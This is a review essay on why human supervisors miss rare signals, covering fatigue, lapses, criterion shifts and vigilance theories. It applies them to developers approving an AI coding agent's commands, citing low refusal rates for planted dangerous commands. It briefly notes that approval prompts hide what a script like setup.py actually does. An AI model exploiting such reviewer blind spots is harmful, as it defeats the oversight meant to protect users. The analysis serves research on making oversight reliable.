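# Fatigue, Inattention and Attentional Bias as Sources of Repeated Human Error in Safety-Critical Oversight

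## Oversight tasks and the ways attention can fail in them

In an oversight task, a person watches or reviews a process and must notice and act on occasional problems. Radiologists reading screening images, baggage screeners, factory inspectors, pharmacists checking prescriptions and pilots flying on autopilot all do this work. Competent people in all these jobs tend to make the same kinds of errors repeatedly. They overlook problems that are rare, that arise when they are tired or distracted, or that do not fit the explanation they already hold. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) traces the experimental study of such errors to 1943, when the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The same problem now affects AI policy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026)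 notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk, and that putting a person in the role does not make the oversight reliable.

Programmers now do one such task every day when they review the commands of an AI coding agent, a program that works towards a goal by running one command after another on a computer. In many set-ups, the agent shows the developer each command before running it, and the developer approves or refuses it. This makes the developer a supervisor, someone who watches an automated system or reviews its output and can intervene. There can be hundreds of requests in an afternoon, nearly all for harmless commands such as listing files or running tests. Occasionally, a command would wipe a database or send a password file to a stranger's server. That command is the signal, the thing the supervisor is there to detect. Refusing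 it is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Refusing a harmless command is a false alarm, which wastes a little time and causes some irritation.

Misses in this task seem to be very common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so developers whose own work is at risk may well refuse more often. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come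 from different people. Still, the miss rate was above 80%, so misses would probably remain common even after correcting for these limitations.

### Fatigue and the states people confuse with it

Fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which is usually called "approval fatigue", but the figures alone don't show that people got tired. Anthropic counted earlier requests, which measures time on task, meaning how long someone has been working or how many items they have handled. Researchers commonly treat the last part of a long session as a fatigued state, although *Beyond the time-on-task* notes some evidence against this assumption. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who admitted to clicking through familiar requests, blamed time pressure and information overload as well as fatigue.

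Mental work causes mental fatigue, which *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue* (Bach, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2026) describes as reduced focus and concentration with a sense of mental fog, distinct from sleepiness. Fatigue, sleepiness and boredom can be told apart by what ends them. Fatigue calls for rest, with or without sleep. Sleepiness is a propensity to fall asleep, and usually only sleep resolves it, according to *Development and validation of the tiredness identification index* (Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's survey of some 6,700 adults in the United Kingdom, sleepiness was associated with shorter sleep and a higher risk of sleep apnoea, while fatigue was associated with insomnia. Boredom, which a supervisor may feel even after sleeping well, is the unpleasant state of wanting to be absorbed in something and not managing it. According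 to *The state of boredom*, it disappears when the person drops the activity.

Low arousal is harder to identify. Hemmerich and colleagues use "arousal" to mean the body's general level of wakefulness and readiness to react, not directed at anything in particular. Drowsiness lies at its lower end. Boredom feels like low arousal, but *A German Validation of Four Questionnaires* cites evidence that heart rate and skin conductance rise in bored people, so the feeling can differ from the bodily state.

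Fatigue can also be active, caused by long stretches of demanding work, or passive, caused by monotony with too little to do. A developer who has to work hard to understand every command risks active fatigue, while one who has pressed "approve" two hundred times without needing to think risks passive fatigue. Reducing the workload would probably make passive fatigue worse.

In practice the states tend to occur together, which is why people often treat them as one. *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) partly separated them: harder tasks raised workload and fatigue, while waking people after two hours of sleep mainly raised drowsiness and mind wandering. But the fatigue score included ratings of workload and sleepiness, so the separation is less clear than those results suggest. Official usage doesn't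 separate the states. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, quoted in *Fatigue in Aviation*, groups sleep loss, long wakefulness, the body clock and workload under "fatigue". When an accident report in that tradition names fatigue as a cause, the cause could be any of these.

### How a signal gets past a supervisor

A person can be in one of these states without making an error, as when a tired developer still refuses a dangerous command. The states matter because they can lead to a miss, in at least three ways.

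One way attention can fail is a lapse, a short period in which the person is not processing the task at all. The developer may still be looking at the screen and pressing the key. Lapses are often caused by mind wandering, the drift of attention to unrelated thoughts, but a moment of near-sleep can also cause one. Pharmacists in *Subjective Perceptions of Occupational Fatigue in Community Pharmacists* described checking prescriptions on "autopilot" and realising it only when their focus came back, or when they found they had forgotten the details of a prescription they had just verified.

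A supervisor who is paying full attention can still miss a signal if their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reporting one, is too high. After two hundred harmless requests, an odd-looking command is probably harmless too, and refusing it would interrupt the work. The developer therefore requires more evidence before refusing, and at four o'clock approves a command they would have refused that morning. This kind of shift is one possible explanation for the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of signals when they are rare.

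Attention can also fail because of a mental set, an established line of thought that steers attention towards what fits it and away from alternatives. For example, if the developer believes that the agent is clearing out temporary files, they might read a command to delete a folder as more tidying and not look closely at which folder it is. If error messages then appear and the developer explains each of them away, the mental set has become a fixation error, which means persisting with a diagnosis or plan despite evidence against it.

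Showing the developer the same command again would distinguish these cases fairly well. A developer who had a lapse would most likely catch the problem this time. One whose criterion had shifted might say they had wondered about the command when they first saw it. One with a mental set would probably approve it again for the same reason.

Some misses have nothing to do with attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests show commands but not their effects, so a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

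### Measuring sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person can tell signals from non-signals and how readily that person reports a signal. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, which in the developer's case is how suspicious the command looks. The evidence varies around a low average for harmless commands and a higher average for dangerous ones, and the two spreads overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of dangerous commands above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless commands above it.

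Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, is the distance from the halfway point between the averages to the line the observer is using. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. On a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. A hit rate of 0.90 places the criterion 1.282 standard deviations below the average dangerous command, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 places it 1.645 above the average harmless one. The sum of these two distances is d′, the gap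 between the two averages. When c is zero, the observer favors neither response. A positive c means a conservative criterion, with more misses and fewer false alarms.

Now take two reviewers, A and B, who each check 1,000 commands of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| d′ | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| c | 0.18 | 0.90 |
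| Dangerous commands missed | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless commands refused | 49 | about 10 |
| Share of all decisions correct | 94.9% | 98.4% |

B discriminates almost as well as A but misses three times as many signals. B still looks better on the measure a manager is most likely to use, the total number of mistakes, which is about 51 for A and 16 for B. Harmless commands are so common that false alarms make up most of that total. Whether A's four extra catches are worth 39 extra interruptions depends on how much harm a miss does, and they are worth it if a miss means losing a database.

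A fall in the hit rate can reflect lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion, and the hit rate alone does not show which. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about the vigilance decrement, the fall in detected signals as time on a watch increases. Lower sensitivity brings fewer hits and more false alarms, while a stricter criterion brings fewer of both. When observers hardly ever raise false alarms to begin with, that rate has no room to fall, and the two explanations become impossible to tell apart. Anthropic's figures have a similar gap because the company does not report how often the same testers refused harmless commands. The difference matters in practice because loosening the criterion does not help someone who can no longer tell a good item from a bad one.

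Lapses can also distort d′ and c. Suppose reviewer A stops processing one command in five and approves those by default. The hit rate drops to 0.72 and the false-alarm rate to 0.04, which gives a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 0.58. By the formulas, A has become less sensitive and more conservative, although A's sensitivity and criterion are unchanged on the commands A still processes.

The formulas also assume that both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width especially doubtful, and it can't be checked from yes-or-no answers alone. Rare signals cause another problem. A reviewer who sees only three signals and catches all three has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of signals and non-signals, before calculating the rates.

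### Random and systematic error

Random errors have no consistent direction. When radiologists measure a tumour, some measurements are a little high and others a little low, so the average of many is close to the true size. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove them. If everyone uses the same misprinted ruler, taking more measurements only makes them more confident in the wrong number. An attentional bias is a systematic error because it consistently skews what a person attends to or reports. A conservative criterion makes people more likely to report that nothing is wrong, and a mental set draws their attention to whatever fits their current explanation.

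Lapses occur largely at random, and nobody can predict which command will arrive while a developer is distracted. But when the habitual response is "approve", a lapse can turn a hit into a miss and almost never produces a false alarm, so the errors don't cancel out. Even averaged over a thousand developers, lapses steadily reduce detection. If they become more frequent late in a shift, they will increase during the same hours for everyone on that shift.

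A second checker adds less protection when both checkers tend to miss the same items. If each of two people misses 10% of signals, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same signal 1% of the time. If they miss the same items for the same reason, both will miss 10%, and the second checker will catch nothing the first missed. Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes another's miss on the same item more likely. Lapses that occur at unrelated times create little dependence, but a shared mental set creates a great deal, for instance when the second checker reads the first's conclusion before looking at the evidence.

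Automation introduces two further tendencies. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right, as when a developer no longer reads an agent's commands before approving them. Automation bias is relying on a system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of examining the evidence oneself. A developer shows this bias by reading a command, doubting it, and approving it anyway because the agent has labelled it safe. Authors do not always distinguish the two terms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses "automation bias" both for over-trusting a system's outputs and for no longer maintaining an independent understanding of the task.

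### Kinds of evidence

In a laboratory, the experimenter plants the signals, knows about every miss, and can change one condition at a time to isolate causes, but misses have no harmful consequences. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss Hancock's argument that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of how laboratories impose the monitoring task, and reply that studies of automated driving and military surveillance find similar declines.

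Workplace records cover decisions with real stakes, which laboratory studies lack, but they include a miss only if somebody discovers it later, such as when a tumour has grown or a database has been lost. Accident investigations can reconstruct a single sequence of decisions minute by minute, and they give the most detailed view of people keeping to an explanation despite growing evidence against it. Because these investigations start from a bad outcome, they can't show how often the same state of mind did no harm.

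Reliability calculations estimate how much protection a supervisor or second checker adds, given a miss rate and a degree of dependence between the checks. The estimates are no better than the dependence figure, which is usually unmeasured. Trials of remedies come closest to testing an explanation directly. For example, a rest break should do little for misses caused by a mental set. However, a remedy can also work for reasons its designers did not anticipate.

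## Laboratory experiments on long watches and the theories they test

The British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to explain why radar operators missed submarines. He designed a laboratory task that reproduced the monotony of their job but little else. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps around a blank white background for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped two steps. Hemmerich and colleagues write that, in the results Mackworth published in 1948, detection dropped steeply during the first half hour and more gradually after that.

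Some of Mackworth's other results are harder to explain than the decline itself. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, report that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or prevent the decline, but urging observers to be especially attentive made no difference. A phone call was enough to restore detection, so the observers could evidently still see double jumps late in the watch, but they couldn't keep detecting them just by trying.

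Experimenters have since reproduced the vigilance decrement in hundreds of studies, and it sometimes appears within five minutes of the start. The smooth curve mostly describes group averages. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual results rarely follow it.

### Less able to detect signals, or less willing to report them

For fifteen years most researchers counted hits and paid little attention to false alarms, so they could not tell lower sensitivity from a stricter criterion. In 1963 two teams applied signal detection theory to the problem. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that sensitivity (d′) held steady during a watch while the criterion became stricter. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose observers looked for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand, found that d′ fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where observers had to say which of several alternatives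 contained the signal and so could not become reluctant to report one.

Klein and Feltmate point out that the hit rate in Broadbent and Gregory's study never fell, so there was no decrement to explain. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. Observers answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Again, d′ did not fall.

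The pace of events seemed to account for some of the disagreement. When Jane Mackworth switched to brighter flashes as signals, d′ fell if the ordinary flashes came quickly and held steady if they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman, at first with Davies, then sorted the published experiments by type of task and concluded that sensitivity fell only when events arrived at least once every 2.5 seconds or so and the task was "successive", meaning that observers compared each event with a standard held in memory. In a "simultaneous" task, everything observers need for the judgement is in front of them.

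Parasuraman tested this with sounds presented 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, they listened for a tone slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would under a stricter criterion, but sensitivity (d′) declined only in the successive task at the faster rate. On this account, a developer who approves two hundred commands in an afternoon is working far too slowly to lose sensitivity, so any decline in refusals would come from a stricter criterion.

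In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of the spread in the data. The average across all conditions was 0.71, which is large by the usual standards in psychology, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The standardised drop averaged 0.72 in the 45 conditions with fast, successive judgements of physical features, where Parasuraman's scheme predicted a loss, but 0.91 in the seven conditions with slow, simultaneous judgements, where it predicted none. Some categories contained only a handful of conditions, so the differences between categories are uncertain. Still, See and colleagues had good reason to conclude that the loss was much more widespread than people had thought, provided that the original studies had measured sensitivity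 properly.

### When false alarms have no room to fall

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that most of those studies had not shown a real loss of sensitivity. False alarms in vigilance experiments are usually so rare that a stricter criterion can't lower their rate any further, so calculated d′ falls even if only the criterion has changed.

Suppose an observer sees 200 non-signals in each half of a watch and starts with a true false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Most likely there will be no false alarms in either half. In the second half the observer becomes more cautious, and the hit rate falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Because z is infinite for a rate of zero, the experimenter applies the usual correction and enters 0.5/201, or about 0.0025, as the false-alarm rate for both halves. The measured d′ is 1.64 + 2.81 = 4.45 in the first half and 0.84 + 2.81 = 3.65 in the second. Sensitivity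 did not change, but the 0.8 shift in criterion appears entirely as a loss of d′.

Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task designed to produce more false alarms. People watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included "lures", the names of animals without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the calculation included every non-target. When the calculation for the group that saw lures included only targets and lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the criterion still shifted.

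Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that the criterion estimate uses the same false-alarm rate as d′, so a floor in that rate distorts both and isn't evidence that a criterion shift explains the whole decline. This is correct, but it also means that the pooled data can't establish a sensitivity loss. Fraulini and colleagues also noted that many studies found the decline with A′, which makes fewer assumptions than d′ about how the evidence is distributed. But A′ doesn't help much, because in simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe, it fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, whatever the true sensitivity. The figure of 0.71 is therefore probably too high, though nobody can say by how much without better data from the same tasks.

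The objection doesn't reach Jane Mackworth and Taylor's experiment, in which most conditions produced plenty of false alarms. Lapses might explain that one.

### How lapses produce one-sided errors

Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that observers sometimes just stop attending to the display. Suppose someone lapses on a proportion L of items and, during a lapse, says "signal" with probability g, the guess rate. When attentive, this person has a hit rate of h and a false-alarm rate of f. The rates an experimenter records are mixtures of the two states:

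recorded hit rate = (1 − L)h + Lg

recorded false-alarm rate = (1 − L)f + Lg

Lapses therefore change the hit rate by L(g − h) and the false-alarm rate by L(g − f). If g is zero, as it is for a developer who approves everything while distracted, the hit rate falls by Lh and the false-alarm rate by Lf. Since h is usually much larger than f, the hit rate falls by much more.

Reviewer A approved one command in five without processing it, so L = 0.2 and g = 0. With h = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the recorded hit rate is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 and the recorded false-alarm rate is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Calculating d′ and c from these recorded rates made A's d′ appear to fall from 2.93 to 2.33 and c appear to rise from 0.18 to 0.58.

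The total number of errors is just as misleading. Among 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous, these lapses raise the average number of misses from 2 to 5.6 but lower false alarms from 49 to about 39, so total errors fall from 51 to about 45. A manager who tracked only the total would think the distracted reviewer had improved.

The direction of the errors depends on the guess rate. If the same reviewer tossed a coin during lapses (g = 0.5), the recorded rates would be 0.82 and 0.14. Misses and false alarms would both increase, d′ would drop to 2.00, and c would fall to 0.08, so the reviewer would appear less conservative. Random inattention becomes a systematic tendency to miss things only because the default response in most oversight tasks is to do nothing or let the item through.

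Lapses of attention still lower scores in a forced-choice test, even though the test removes the effect of the observer's criterion. An observer who chooses correctly between two alternatives 95% of the time when attentive, but guesses on a fifth of the trials, will be right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. If lapses became more common during Jane Mackworth and Taylor's watches, the measured d′ would have fallen even if the observers, when attentive, could see the pauses as well as they did at the start.

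### Separating the causes with psychometric curves

An ordinary vigilance experiment yields two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but researchers want to know four: the criterion, sensitivity, the lapse rate and the guess rate. Varying the strength of the signal solves this problem. An attentive person hardly ever misses a very strong signal, so any misses of such signals are most likely lapses.

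A psychometric curve plots how often people say "signal" against the strength of the stimulus. It is usually S-shaped. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, write the underlying model as an equation, which in simpler notation is

P(yes) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − k)/s) + L × g

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, k is the cutoff above which the person reports a signal, and s is the internal noise, or random error in the person's processing. Φ reverses z by converting a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. For very weak stimuli, Φ is close to 0 and the curve levels off at Lg. For very strong stimuli, Φ is close to 1 and the curve levels off at 1 − L + Lg. The difference between these two levels is 1 − L, which gives the lapse rate L, and the height of the lower level then gives the guess rate g. A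 stricter criterion shifts the steep middle of the curve to the right, while a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. By the last block, participants had a more conservative criterion, more frequent lapses and lower sensitivity, which seemed to support each of the competing theories of why vigilance declines.

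Later studies have given little support to the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted the same kind of curve to existing data from 553 people on a different task. They found clear changes in criterion and lapse rate but none in sensitivity. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it, not their eyesight, had deteriorated. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, ran a preregistered replication, with methods fixed in advance, and attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

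The largest new experiment tested for a loss of sensitivity under conditions likely to produce one. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) asked 356 people to judge whether the distance between two small probes exceeded a standard. The task was fast and difficult, with the probes appearing in moving visual noise 40 times a minute. Over time the participants became more conservative, lapsed more often and were less likely to guess "signal" during a lapse, but the data gave decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent sensitivity loss to a misspecified model, meaning that the equation fitted to the data was the wrong one.

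Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with a different design in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. When people respond only to signals, a missing response can mean either that they judged there was no signal or that they were not paying attention. To separate the two, they had people press one key for images that stayed on screen for 1.64 seconds and another for those that stayed for 2.04 seconds. Over time, the criterion rose while d′ stayed about the same. Omissions also increased, but they did not cause the rise in criterion.

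Measured sensitivity still falls in some experiments that rely on hit and false-alarm rates alone, as it did in the control group of *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison and colleagues, 2026). Such a result can't decide the question, because lapses and low false-alarm rates also affect d′.

#### A monitoring task with numbers

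Most of these tasks involve seeing or hearing something faint. Supervisors of automated systems more often have to judge what information means. Gyles and colleagues tried to isolate that kind of judgement with a task in which participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds a screen showed four three-digit readings of network activity. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, both with a standard deviation of 20, and a fifth of the screens showed malicious activity. Because the two means were one standard deviation apart, a participant who used only one reading could reach a d′ of at most 1. Averaging the four readings halves the standard deviation, so the best possible d′ was 2.

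Among 180 people tested over twelve minutes, hits fell by only about one percentage point, because opposing changes partly offset each other. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials and the guess rate fell from 0.70 to 0.56, but internal noise decreased, so people became slightly better at judging the numbers. When Gyles and colleagues calculated the two effects separately, better judgement raised hits by about one percentage point, while the changes in lapses and guesses lowered them by a little more than one. The criterion did not shift, perhaps because the instructions had said that malicious readings tend to exceed 500, which is easy to remember.

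A guess rate of 0.70 is surprisingly high for a task in which only a fifth of the screens are malicious. At that rate, the lapse formula suggests that inattention early in the session barely lowered the hit rate and mostly added false alarms. By the last four minutes, when the guess rate was lower, inattention was lowering the hit rate by about one and a half percentage points. The estimate comes from a small number of lapses, so it may not be very accurate, but lapses early in the session were clearly less one-sided than they would be for a developer who approves by default.

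| Study | People | Criterion | Sensitivity | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | 99 | Stricter | Fell | More |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | 553 | Stricter | No change found | More |
| McCarley and colleagues | 356 | Stricter | Evidence against a loss | More |
| Gyles and colleagues | 180 | No shift | Improved slightly | More |

More frequent lapses are the only result all four analyses share. However, the lapse rate may not measure inattention alone. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* (2024) describes how the same flat ends can appear in a curve when the outcome of one trial influences people's response on the next. Averaging over many such trials produces errors on strong signals that only look like inattention. In the monitoring task, at least, the average lapse rate of about 6% was close to the rate at which people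 in another study said their minds were elsewhere when interrupted and asked.

### Theories in which attention runs out or drifts away

According to resource depletion theory, attention draws on limited mental resources, which a watch uses up faster than they can recover. If so, people should gradually get worse at telling signals from non-signals, and get worse faster when the task is harder. The evidence that difficulty matters is decent. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell more over time when the task relied on spatial working memory. People also find vigilance tasks hard, and participants in the network-monitoring experiment rated their mental effort at about 80 out of 100. Fraulini and colleagues add that blood flow to the brain slows during a watch, and slows more in successive tasks than in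 simultaneous ones.

The slower blood flow is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it could equally mean that people have stopped trying. McCarley and colleagues made their task fast and noisy to strain people's resources, but sensitivity did not fall, which counts against the theory's central prediction. It is also hard to see how a phone call could refill an empty reserve. One proposal is that the reserve is glycogen, a form of stored glucose that the brain can draw on in short bursts when a task seems worth it. This would explain quick recoveries, but Hemmerich and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish whether glucose and glycogen play any causal role.

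Mindlessness theory starts from the opposite assumption, that watching is too easy. Repetition makes responses automatic, so people carry on with the task without paying attention to it. Mind-wandering theory adds that their attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Both theories predict that lapses increase with time and that making a dull task more engaging helps. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did better when the task was more varied or when they had a second task. People also report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links those thoughts to worsening performance.

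Such links don't establish which comes first, since people who find a task increasingly difficult may give up and think about something else. The theories also don't easily explain the studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines. Both sides may be partly right. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under light and heavy mental load but not under moderate load, although later studies have not always reproduced the result.

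Thomson, Besner and Smilek had offered a compromise in 2015, the year before their objection to d′. In their resource-control theory, total attention stays constant throughout a watch, and the mind wanders by default. Keeping attention on the task requires executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and suppress whatever competes with it. This control weakens over time, so more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. The theory's distinctive prediction is that executive control and vigilance should decline together, and that people whose control holds steady should show little or no decrement.

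Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested this with data from 617 people. In a 33-minute session, participants reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side, which pointed the same or the opposite way. The extra time and errors caused by conflicting arrows measured executive control. On other trials, participants had to notice when the central arrow was slightly out of line, which measured vigilance. The declines in vigilance and executive control were only weakly correlated, and one of the main measures of declining control was unreliable for individuals.

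Luna and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier studies went against the theory. In one, executive control did not decline over a session, although the task was also unlikely to produce a vigilance decrement. In the other, experimenters tired people's executive control before the watch began, and those people then performed no worse than anyone else. Another difficulty is that the theory does not explain why control weakens.

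### Theories in which people adjust to the task

The opportunity-cost model explains the decline as a change in priorities. Attention is limited, so using it on a dull display means giving up its other possible uses. People continually compare the task with these alternatives, largely without awareness. When the alternatives seem better, the task starts to feel effortful and attention moves elsewhere. In this model no resource has run out, so a sufficient incentive should restore performance at any point.

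*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which people worked for two hours. Their performance declined, as did the response of their pupils, a sign of arousal. Both recovered when the experimenters then offered a reward. If the decline had come from a depleted mental reserve, the offer should not have reversed it.

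In earlier studies, Esterman and colleagues had paid people for each correct response and found better performance overall but the same decline over time. That result could fit depletion, but motivation may also have fallen, because the amount still at stake shrinks as people earn money steadily through a session. Esterman and colleagues therefore compared two versions of a ten-minute task in which 36 people pressed a key for photographs of cities and held back for occasional mountains. Both versions put $18 at stake. In one, each wrong press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, a single wrong press on one specially marked mountain would cost the full $18, and that mountain appeared only after the ten minutes were up.

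Performance showed the usual decline when losses were small and continuous. The decline was less steep when one large loss lay ahead, mainly among people who did that version second. This supports the opportunity-cost model, though not strongly, because only 18 people did the two versions in each order, and the dependence on order suggests that practice also mattered. Average accuracy did not differ reliably between the versions. A flatter decline with a similar average could mean that people held back early and saved their effort for the large loss, which would also be consistent with depletion.

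According to expectancy theory, which is older, observers keep a running estimate of how often signals occur and adjust how readily they report one. They expect too many signals at the start of a session, often because the practice trials contained plenty. As the watch goes on and few signals appear, they become more reluctant to report one. The theory therefore predicts that their criterion becomes stricter while their sensitivity stays the same.

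A. Craig gave this idea a precise form, probability matching, in which people tend to report about as many signals as there really are. When signals are rare, matching leads people to miss more of them. The reviewer with a d′ of 2.93 refuses 67 commands, made up of 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones. To refuse only 20 with the same sensitivity, the reviewer would have to raise c from 0.18 to about 1.0. The hit rate would fall to about 0.68, and six or seven dangerous commands would get through instead of two.

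Craig's analysis of 30 published studies found that people typically begin by reporting too many signals and move towards one report per signal, as Klein and Feltmate recount. Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment, which varied the share of signals between 2% and 36%, also fits this theory. People reported more readily when signals were common, and their criterion became stricter over time mainly when signals were rare, with no change in d′. The theory could also explain why the criterion did not shift in the network-monitoring task, if knowing the number 500 meant that participants did not have to learn where to set it.

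But expectancy alone can't explain why lapses increase, or why a phone call restores detection when it carries no information about how common signals are. Fraulini and colleagues also note that Craig considered probability matching a side effect of poor training. If that is right, part of the laboratory decrement comes from practice sessions in which signals are more frequent than in the watch itself. An experienced worker would already know that signals are rare and might start each shift with a strict criterion. Detection would then hardly decline during the shift, because it would be low from the start.

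### Whether unbroken attention is possible

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that the way the brain works prevents anyone from staying fully attentive for long. They cite evidence that brain rhythms make perception slightly better and worse several times a second, and that nerve cells adapt and need to recover. People also have to refresh a goal periodically to keep it active, which briefly takes attention away from the task. A network of brain regions that is active during mind wandering also supports memory and creative thought, so suppressing it permanently would have drawbacks of its own.

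They criticize each of the main theories for not showing that lapses are inevitable. They say resource depletion theory can't explain how quickly performance drops or how quickly a short break restores it. Mindlessness theory doesn't explain why performance declines in complex and engaging tasks, and resource control theory describes how control weakens without showing that it has to.

Sharpe and Tyndall discuss some apparent counterexamples. Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can concentrate for unusually long periods, and the drug modafinil reduces the decline even in people who have slept well. Sharpe and Tyndall reply that close measurement still reveals fluctuations in elite performers, and that drugs and training help people manage the limits without removing them.

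The conclusion that perfect vigilance is impossible seems right, and hardly anyone disputes it. Some of the evidence doesn't bear much on missed signals, however. A dip in perception that lasts a fraction of a second could hide a flash on a radar screen, but not a command that stays on the screen until the developer presses a key. Missing such a command takes a lapse of several seconds or a decision not to look closely. The argument also doesn't establish how often lapses occur. It is compatible with one an hour or one a minute, and that difference is most of what matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a human supervisor. The claim that the experts' long periods of concentration only reflect "managed" limits is also hard to test, since any success short of perfection would fit it.

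### Where the dispute stands

The psychometric studies favour a combination of expectancy, which explains the stricter criterion, and inattention (mind wandering or mindlessness), which explains the lapses. McCarley and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. According to Gyles and colleagues' summary, earlier curve studies attribute most of the fall in detection to the criterion. Resource depletion has the least support as a general explanation because it depends most on a loss of sensitivity.

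It is less clear why attention leaves the task. The recoveries after a reward suggest that people are often able to continue but are, in some sense, no longer willing to. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite two further studies in which greater motivation or interest reduced the decline, along with mind wandering or the use of other media, but they think that no existing theory covers everything. Resource control and opportunity cost are especially hard to tell apart because, in both, attention is still available but directed elsewhere. An experiment would have to show whether people could have kept their attention on the task if they had wanted to, and nobody has a good measure of that.

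It is also still unclear whether sensitivity ever truly falls. Klein and Feltmate think it would be unwarranted to reject the idea completely, and they want researchers to redo Parasuraman's classification with methods that lapses and low false-alarm rates can't distort. If Román-Caballero and colleagues were right about blurred standards, a real loss is most likely to appear in tasks that depend on memory. The 2026 experiment is evidence against that, because its participants also had to compare each pair of probes with a standard.

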